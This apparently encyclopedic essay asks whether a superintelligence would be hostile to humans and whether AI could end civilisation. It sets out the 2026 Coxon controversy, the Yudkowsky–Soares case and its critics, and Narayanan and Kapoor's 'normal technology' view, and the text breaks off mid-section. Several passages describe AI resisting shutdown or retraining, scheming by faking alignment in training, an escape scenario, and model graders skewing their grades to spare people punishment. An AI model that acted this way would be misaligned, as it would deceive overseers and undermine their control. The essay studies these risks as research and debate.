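# Whether superintelligence would be hostile to humans, and whether AI could end civilisation

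## The two questions, about motives and about scale

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether such a system would turn against people, and about whether AI could kill everyone or bring down civilisation. The first question is about motives, meaning what the AI would be trying to do and whether that would set it against humans. The second is a separate question about scale, or how bad the harm could get, whatever its cause. People often conflate the two in public debate, as they did before an unusually large audience in September 2026.

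On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained as a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that his statement had received more than 150 million views by 10 September.

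Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment in a superintelligence. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) describes alignment as the problem of matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to what humans want. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, TechSpot (2026) reported, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until the result is superintelligent. Coxon similarly told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

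Many of the replies were about evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that the post was vague and offered no proof, and she quoted two other journalists, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who made similar complaints. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI risk council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted an older essay of theirs as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in which they object that the percentages are not based on any validated model or method. A Pentagon official spoke of a doom loop. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said "No, I don't have any", and Mason (2026), in *Trump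 brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, reports that he was worried about losing to China.

Two complaints are tangled together in the demand for proof. One is that Coxon showed no misconduct, and here the critics are right. He more or less granted it himself: he said in an interview, which Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. The other complaint is that he never explained how everyone would die. Screenshots could not settle a claim about a machine that does not exist yet, but a reader can fairly ask for a mechanism, and Coxon conceded on X that he found specific scenarios very difficult to convey. (Forlini's further charge, that he had nothing to propose, seems a bit harsh. He did float a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.)

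The debate continued through the autumn. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* went through four arguments that the psychologist Steven Pinker had made against fears of superintelligence. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in a post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers his post and new demands in Congress for a ban. Coxon told an audience at Stanford that he was no longer sure he had been right to leave. He had also kept his OpenAI shares, and according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* he agreed that they were blood money. Keeping the shares may affect his credibility as a witness, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence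 would kill anyone.

### Motives

In this literature, an AI has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the way. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else, as money does for most people. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Most misalignment is fairly mundane, such as a chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted candour.

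Hostility is narrower. It means aiming to harm humans, as an AI would if a doomsday cult had trained it to kill as many people as possible. A rough test is whether the AI would keep hurting people if it gained nothing else from it.

An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, so it may harm people as a side effect or remove them as an obstacle. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximiser, an AI whose only task is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. It would harm people without hating them, because they need the same land and metal and might try to switch it off. If sparing them did not reduce the number of paper clips it could make, it would have no reason to harm them or to help them.

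Two parties have a conflict of interest when their goals cannot both be met in full, which requires neither hatred nor indifference. Suppose an AI gives real weight to human welfare but also aims to keep its present goals, while its developers plan to retrain it. The two sides are in conflict even if each wishes the other well. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) expect conflicts of this kind between powerful AI systems and people because resources are scarce and humanity intends to keep AI under control.

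The violence of a scenario is very weak evidence of which of these motives the AI has. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage. By the definitions above, this AI is indifferent, even though the passage sounds hateful. It kills people because they have become an impediment, and its robots then scan the victims' brains for future study or revival.

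Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". On their view, a debate about what AI will want starts from a mistaken premise. Their objection applies to the question of motives but leaves the question of scale open, since people can do a great deal of damage with a technology that has no motives, such as electricity.

### Scale

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon with a phrase about "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". What outcomes are similarly bad to extinction? Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked exactly that, with some exasperation, and proposed going back to a standard way of breaking risk down:

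R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of whatever is at risk, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. The exposure could be every human life from some date on or one city's water supply, and Benthall thinks mundane exposures like the second are far more likely. The formula has no term for motive, which can affect the risk only by making a harmful event more probable (H) or harder to withstand (V).

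The outcomes under discussion run roughly as follows, from the mildest up:

- Serious social harm. Attackers take down electrical grids, water systems or banks, with chaos and some loss of life. Or automation leaves large numbers of people "permanently unemployable", a possibility that an Anthropic researcher named Lin raises in Business Today's *Anthropic researcher calls for AI slowdown*.
- Mass-casualty catastrophe, for which Cappelen and colleagues set the threshold at millions of deaths. Gulf News describes a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which people make novel pathogens in a laboratory and release them in several places, at a time when AI may be transforming pathogen design.
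- Civilisational collapse, the loss of large-scale social order and industry, with survivors who may or may not recover. A nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it could do this. RAND's researchers judged that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this might change if governments build it into the chain of decision.
- Loss of control. AI systems hold political power over humanity, though people may keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. An AI commands the army and sets the budget; people still marry, worship and move house as they please.
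- Loss of autonomy. AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own lives, much like well-fed animals in a zoo.
- Near-extinction, in which the human population stays drastically reduced over thousands of years. A few scattered bands might live on at the edges of land that machines have taken over.
- Extinction, the death of every human being, which is how the pathogen story in *AI 2027* ends.

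The rungs measure two different things. Those for catastrophe and collapse measure death and destruction, while those for loss of control and loss of autonomy measure who is in charge. An AI could in principle take control without killing anyone, so an AI takeover, in the usual sense of AI systems gaining control over the future against human wishes, could end on any of the top four rungs. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, distinguished between losing control and mass death. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens "then most people could die", as quoted by Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

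Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways in which humanity fails to survive, but not loss of control alone. Many people would find that exclusion hard to accept, since Wang was warning against permanent rule by machines. Cappelen and his co-authors invite readers to substitute their own terms and point out that a stricter notion of doom will have a lower probability. Their list does not include civilisational collapse as a separate category. They look ahead a few thousand years, so a collapse from which people recovered in three or four centuries would presumably count as survival. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

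Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe cannot be compared directly, because they refer to outcomes of different severity. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. In November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a single number for the chance that AI misalignment would stop a person from going about life normally within a year. As Wennerberg quotes him, the reasons could be death, enslavement or collateral damage from wars and bioweapons, so the number covers most of these levels of severity. Lin gave one estimate for an outright takeover and another for AI that would "completely remove humanity from the equation", which could mean killing everyone or only excluding people from decisions.

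### Why one answer does not settle the other

An AI can be hostile and too weak to do much about it, and a catastrophe can happen with no hostile AI anywhere.

| | Harm stays limited | Harm reaches catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI | A cult trains a model to want people dead, but it is no more capable than the models of September 2026 | A superintelligence has the same aim |
| No hostile AI | A criminal gang uses an obedient model to break into a bank | A paper clip maximiser takes the land people live on; or a human group releases a plague that an obedient AI helped to design |

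The plague in the bottom right-hand cell could happen without misalignment, because the AI does what its users intend. Gulf News reports that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI against their enemies. Coxon and Hubinger fear something closer to the paper clip case.

Motive still affects the odds, because a hostile system is more dangerous than an equally capable one that isn't hostile. But proving that a superintelligence would hate nobody would rule out only the top right-hand cell of the table. Cappelen and colleagues draw a similar distinction by describing four ways humanity might survive: the science of AI stalls; people ban the dangerous research; powerful AI arrives with goals that keep it from destroying anyone; or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Only one of these depends on the AI having acceptable goals.

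### How the argument developed

Bostrom published the paper clip example in 2003. Five years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win at chess. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the reasoning its present form in two central claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as self-preservation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both claims to a general readership. After this work, the case that a superintelligence would be dangerous no longer depended on its hating humans. Anyone who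 wanted to show that it would be safe now had to rule out indifference as well as hatred, which is much harder.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Statement gives the scale of the risk but doesn't mention motives. People who feared terrorists with an obedient AI could therefore sign it as readily as people who feared a machine takeover, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. It also doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so the objection raised against Coxon in 2026 would have applied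 to the Statement too.

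## The case that a superintelligence would kill everyone without hating anyone

On 16 September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book arguing that an indifferent superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In 2000, when he still wanted to build a superintelligence himself, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. They mean the title literally, and "anyone" includes a careful, well-intentioned company if it uses methods like today's.

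The reasoning is older than the book. Yudkowsky set out much of it in blog posts between 2005 and 2008, and Bostrom gave it a systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). To the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence he added the claim that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future by itself. Bostrom thought that enough work on the problem might avert a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods have no real chance of doing so. Their case has five premises:

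1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and do not specify what the systems will want.
2. Training gives a system goals that match the intended ones only in the conditions of training.
3. For very few of the goals that could result is a world full of flourishing people the best means.
4. A superintelligence could act on its goals even if people tried to stop it.
5. People could not correct the first failure, because by then they would be dead or powerless.

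None of these five premises involves hatred, so evidence that AI systems have no malice would not affect any of them. In his review of the book, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems have shown no malice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect any.

### From training to goals

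A language model is a very large set of numbers. Its developers choose a way to score its output, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Nobody writes down what the finished system should want, and nobody can yet reliably work this out from the numbers. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted.

Collier (2025) argued in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the facts about gradient descent matter little to the case. She noted that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the worry had always been that people know neither how to write down the right values nor how to set up a process that produces them. That seems a fair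 account of the worry, but it also means that Collier is partly right. If the conclusion was the same for hand-written AI, the facts about gradient descent cannot be the main reason for it.

Growing a system does not by itself give it wants, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". Lawfare's review, which quotes this line, uses chess engines as an example. Any successful engine protects its queen because doing so reliably helps it win, so in this respect it behaves as though it wanted to keep the queen. Companies are also trying to build agents that pursue goals for long periods without supervision, because such agents would be useful and would sell.

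The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* was not persuaded that a capable AI must come to want things. A later note on the same review mentions an Anthropic report that may point the other way. Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When Anthropic gave them the same task but attached the punishment to positive grades, the rate fell to 3%. A grader with no preferences beyond grading accurately would not have shifted like that. (Sparing authors a punishment is not a very alien thing to want, though.)

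### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the gap between training and goals mainly by comparing training with natural selection. The comparison goes like this.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. Human ancestors who ate calorie-rich food tended to leave more of them. Selection produced creatures who liked the taste of sugar, fat and salt, rather than creatures who wanted descendants or had any notion of a calorie. For a very long time this made no difference, because sweet foods were things like fruit and honey, and anyone who sought out sweetness got the calories too. An observer could not have told from our ancestors' behaviour whether they wanted the taste or the calories.

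Then people learned to make food to suit their tastes. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's example that people often prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, although the bear fat has more calories. People also invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Contraception similarly let them have sex without conceiving.

Selection corresponds to training, descendants to whatever the developers were aiming for, the liking for sweetness to what the AI ends up wanting, and food chemistry to the new options a superintelligence would have. The analogy is meant to prove a fairly limited point, which the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. You can know how selection or training produced a mind and still know little about what it will want outside that setting. Concluding that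 the AI's goals would be bad for people takes a separate premise, that few goals are best served by keeping people around. The analogy does suggest that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, since people could pursue sweetness without calories only once they had the power to separate the two.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that some mismatches might appear only after a system had thought for a long time about what it wants, altered itself, or built a successor. Those would be the hardest to find in advance. They concede that if every mismatch showed up early and had an easy fix, a superintelligence would kill everyone only if a fool built it.

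*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose may serve evolution's "goal" rather than defeat it. Someone surrounded by cheap food may well live longer on diet drinks. This objection is harder to make about contraception.

The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the comparison more broadly in his review. He argued that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to make creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in new environments, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent. Developers can also watch a system in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can shape a single mind in fine detail, look inside it to a limited extent, and train away any general appetite for power, which evolution favoured. Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer parallel. He would expect people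 bred very carefully for friendliness all along to stay friendly well beyond present human abilities, though perhaps not indefinitely.

Defenders of the book have two replies. The first is that MacAskill is describing the whole process of developing an AI, while the analogy is about what a single training run does. This is somewhat of a technicality, since what matters is the system that the whole process produces. The second reply is better. Breeders can test an animal in the conditions in which it will live, but nobody can put an AI in a position to take over the world to see what it does. A ruler who doubts a general's loyalty could give him one battalion, then two, and learn very little about what he would do with the entire army. A faked opportunity does not help much either if the general is clever enough to spot it.

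In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right. The problem was easy to reduce, since placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But the experimenters knew exactly how going right differed from reaching the coin, and they could observe the failure safely.

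### Why people would die

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why people would not survive a superintelligence with a goal that nobody intended.

People might die as a side effect of what the AI builds. If its factories and power stations heated the planet beyond what human bodies can stand, and it gave human welfare no weight, it would have no reason to build fewer of them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI could also have other uses for the farmland, water and sunlight that people need, and for the atoms in their bodies. People are also a possible threat to the AI, because they might switch it off or, more seriously, build a rival superintelligence with different goals.

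The first two reasons require only that the AI be indifferent to people. The third comes from conflict with people, and would apply even to an AI that cared about them somewhat, if it cared more about other things. Whether nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to remove threats and gather resources is a separate debate with its own theorems.

All three reasons depend on the premise that few goals call for flourishing people. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as close to self-evident. They write that an AI with strange purposes is as unlikely to produce a good human future by chance as people are to make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones. Collier complained that they seemed to resent having to defend the point. Zvi defended it as obvious. He argued that for almost any target, the best solution has no people in it, and that past AI systems never reached such solutions only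 because they were too weak to find them.

The prime-number comparison shows that human survival would be a coincidence unless the AI's goals referred to people in some way. How likely training is to produce such goals is a separate question. A model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing has learned about people, whereas the builder in the comparison has never heard of prime numbers.

### The counting argument

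One argument is that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but only a small fraction of them would allow people to survive once the system is powerful. Training will therefore probably produce a goal outside that fraction, unless there is some special reason to expect otherwise.

The best-known criticism of this reasoning is directed at a similar argument. In a 2023 report on "scheming", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether an AI might pretend to share its developers' aims during training to gain power later. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have almost any ambitious goal, since pretending would help with nearly all of them, whereas an AI that was not scheming would need much narrower goals.

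Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. Suppose a network trained to sort photographs into ten categories is given 1,000 new ones. It could label them in 10^1000 ways, all compatible with perfect performance on the training photographs, and only one of these is entirely correct. A labelling drawn at random would get about 10% of the photographs right, but trained networks often get more than 90% right. Training evidently favours some solutions strongly over others, and we can learn almost nothing about which ones by counting the alternatives.

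They also objected to the principle of indifference, the rule behind the count, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you list every conceivable goal, nearly all of them are bad for people, but if you list only "cares about people" and "does not", you get fifty-fifty. Belrose and Pope also doubted that an AI has an inner goal, separate from its behaviour, that could be counted. In a memo inspired by a draft of their essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote that the field was partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

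Their criticism succeeds against the strict version of the argument, in which every goal gets an equal chance. Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version, which he called hazy. In that version, there seem to be many ways for training to go wrong and nobody has shown why it would avoid them, so the possibility deserves real weight. The success of photograph classifiers is not a very good answer to that. Engineers spent years finding the designs and methods that make networks work on new data, and before then it would have been reasonable to expect failure. The new photographs are also similar to the old ones, whereas a superintelligence deciding whether it still needs humanity would be in a situation unlike anything in its training.

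So Belrose and Pope remove a reason to expect bad goals but give little reason to expect good ones. If they are right, estimates of how likely bad goals are must rest on evidence about which goals training favours, and Yudkowsky and Soares can no longer justify near-certainty by the number of possible goals alone.

### Whether values have to be exactly right

Katja Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she granted that an AI's values would probably differ from human values but questioned whether a small difference had to be catastrophic. People's values also differ, and most people would not expect the world to end if a stranger with slightly different priorities were put in charge. She also thought the difference might be small, noting that image generators learned from examples what human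 faces look like, including details such as noses, without anyone defining a face for them.

The older reply was that human value is fragile because it has many parts, and a future missing only one of them, such as the desire for new experiences, could be worthless. Yudkowsky no longer relies on this argument. In a remark that Harms quotes, he says that present techniques are too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get some parts of the target roughly right in training, then find outside training that what best satisfies those parts is nothing like what its developers hoped for.

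In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment is a single scale running from bad to good. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not thereby 95% nice, and that nobody should expect it to set aside a decent share of the world for people, because it could be acting nicely for all sorts of reasons. For example, an AI with a taste for grateful conversation could, once it was powerful, satisfy that taste with simple puppets that thank it all day, much as people use sucralose to satisfy a taste for sugar.

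Grace's objection is strongest where the AI does care about actual people, only not very much. Here the outcome depends on how its concerns trade off. Say it divides all resources between people, who get a share h, and everything else it wants, and that its concern for people has a weight of 5%. If value grows in proportion to resources, the AI maximises

0.05 × h + 0.95 × (1 − h)

and the best choice is h = 0. People get nothing, because every unit of resources does more good elsewhere by the AI's lights. But if each extra unit matters less than the one before, it might maximise

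0.05 × log h + 0.95 × log(1 − h)

and then the best choice is h = 0.05, so people get a twentieth of everything. The same slight concern for people gives extinction in one case and a very large estate in the other. Nobody knows which of these a trained AI would be closer to, if either, and both sides tend to write as if it were obvious.

Grace's examples also have limits. A stranger in charge of the world would still need other people to carry out orders and grow food. An image generator that imitates typical faces does well, but when researchers search for the image that a recognition program rates as most face-like, they often get something that is not a face. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that imitated human values might be fine, but one that pursued whatever scored highest on a rough copy of them would not.

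### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the premise with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a craft enters its atmosphere, and NASA seems to have lost the Mars Polar Lander, a project worth more than a hundred million dollars, because its engineers failed to anticipate them. After a comparable failure with a superintelligence, humanity could not try again.

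Collier's main objection was that this makes sense only if AI jumps suddenly from subhuman to superhuman. If progress is gradual, she argued, developers will have years of practice on weaker systems and more than one try. MacAskill also thought the book's argument depended on a jump. Harms answered that it does not, and compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid spotted late. Engineers could draw on everything they already know about spacecraft, but they would still get only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. He welcomes practice on weaker AI systems but considers it practice at a different and easier task. A system too weak to take over has little reason to plan a takeover, so the first one strong enough might also be the first to plan one seriously.

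They then argued about the book's central story, in which engineers at a fictional company called Galvanic leave an AI named Sable thinking overnight for sixteen hours and it works out how to escape. Collier read this as exactly the kind of jump in ability that the authors say their argument does not need. Commenters defending the book answered that Sable only has more of the abilities that earlier systems had. Collier replied by asking why, in that case, lessons from those systems would not help against Sable.

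Harms had said that present work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that, given that AI systems about as capable as future researchers will be helping them. This is a good question, and the asteroid and space probe examples don't answer it. They show why a failure would be final, but not how likely the attempt is to fail.

Collier also disputed the premise that a superintelligence could act on its goals whatever people did. Harms had defined the "It" of the title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, which makes the takeover true by definition. Collier thinks there is a wide range of ability in which an AI outperforms every human expert but still cannot defeat humanity, and that what happens in that range depends on how people respond.

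Marcus also objected that the Sable story depends on so many unlikely events that it is extremely improbable. Zvi replied that the AI in the story tries many routes at once and has fallbacks when one fails. That answers the objection to the plot, but the argument still needs all five premises to be true. A reader who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would arrive at about 59% for the conclusion. That probability is terrifying, but it is far below the certainty expressed in the title.

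Even sympathetic readers don't fully agree with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zvi, who reviewed it very favourably, calls Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, and Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Collier, replying to Harms, pointed out that the book's title predicts that everyone dies. She would have agreed with the weaker claim that there is an unacceptably high chance we might all die.

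## The case that AI will do serious social harm but not end civilisation

Collier thinks an AI could outperform every human expert and still be unable to defeat humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to treating AI as a separate species, base their account of the future on that gap between an AI's abilities and its effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, by coincidence two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, and readers have since treated the two as opposites.

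In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they call AI "normal" because they see no exception in it to the way earlier powerful technologies spread and did damage. They do not mean that it is mundane or predictable. They compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. The word "normal" has caused them some trouble, and they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if they had thought it would get the message across.

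Other critics, such as El Louadi (2025) in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dispute each step of the argument for extinction, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor instead offer a rival account of how any technology changes a society, in which they hardly mention an intelligence explosion.

### Why a very capable AI might change little for years

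Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate them with language models:

1. Researchers develop a method or capability, such as the language model itself.
2. Companies build it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. Early adopters learn what to do with it, for instance by making simple apps for themselves.
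4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt, until (in this example) software is tailored to each person who uses it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. The fourth is the least predictable, because it can require people to reform institutions despite resistance. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. AI helps or harms people when they use it, not when a laboratory trains it, so people have many chances to intervene between a breakthrough and a disaster.

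Their best evidence comes from software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They compiled about 50 such uses and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. A sepsis-prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in internal tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Safety also slowed the development of driverless cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on roads with people on them.

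This is why they give little weight to recursive self-improvement. Even if an AI redesigned itself overnight, drug trials would still take time and hospital boards would still have to approve purchases. They also told readers who had warmed to their thesis after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that this was a misunderstanding, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

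### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence has no single scale, so they reject the line that people who fear superintelligence often draw from a mouse, through humans, to an AI far beyond them. They also think the line measures the wrong thing, because safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A modern surgeon has much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter but vastly more power over disease, thanks to tools and other people's knowledge. They regard AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI with people who have AI to help them.

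On this basis, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Enormous amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but elections involve a good deal of chance. They think skilled forecasters can already predict most of what anyone could know in advance.

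They make a bolder claim about safety, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Control means limiting what a system can do even if its goals are wrong. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to what its job requires, an old security rule called least privilege. Defences against phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords, show the general approach. The best ones are spam filters and browser warnings, not restrictions on the software used to write the emails.

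For failures that are not prevented, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening the likely targets so that damage stays limited and people can recover. Resilience does not require anyone to predict which failure will come. It also helps against a criminal with an obedient AI, which alignment does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. I agree, because slow adoption of AI in hospitals would not make a badly contained system in a laboratory any better contained.

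### The harms they expect instead

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, other risks deserve more attention, including job losses in particular occupations, discrimination, mass surveillance, a polluted supply of information and the concentration of power, all five of which already have real examples.

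The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread job displacement beyond that group.

A federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that an age discrimination lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applications, could go forward on behalf of applicants over 40 across the United States. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says the software discriminates by age, but Workday denies it and no court has decided the question. According to a commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, software that discriminates would be worse than a prejudiced recruiter because it can turn people away at a volume and speed that no person could manage.

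AI has similarly made surveillance cheaper. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas so that it could cancel their visas. The evidence on disinformation is more mixed. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not materialised.

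In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, is about this kind of influence. The institute's researchers stress that most people encounter AI when an employer, landlord or government uses it on them, and they regard the industry's promises of superhuman AI as a myth that helps companies escape scrutiny.

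Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know which social harms will come next. Most observers didn't expect chatbots to flatter users into delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that when *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, made a forecast in 2021 for the following years, his technical predictions were remarkably accurate but his social predictions mostly were not, as he has conceded.

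These cases are very weak evidence of how bad the harm could get, because a list of past events could never include human extinction. Some researchers argue separately that harms like these could add up to an existential catastrophe. The practical consequences are clearer. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

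### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who worry about AI's present harms also think that talk of extinction makes those harms worse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion, and the editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this argument and two others into explicit premises and tested each one. Most of them are philosophers. They are not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but they show their reasoning.

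In their version, the talk draws attention away from present harms in four ways. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too.

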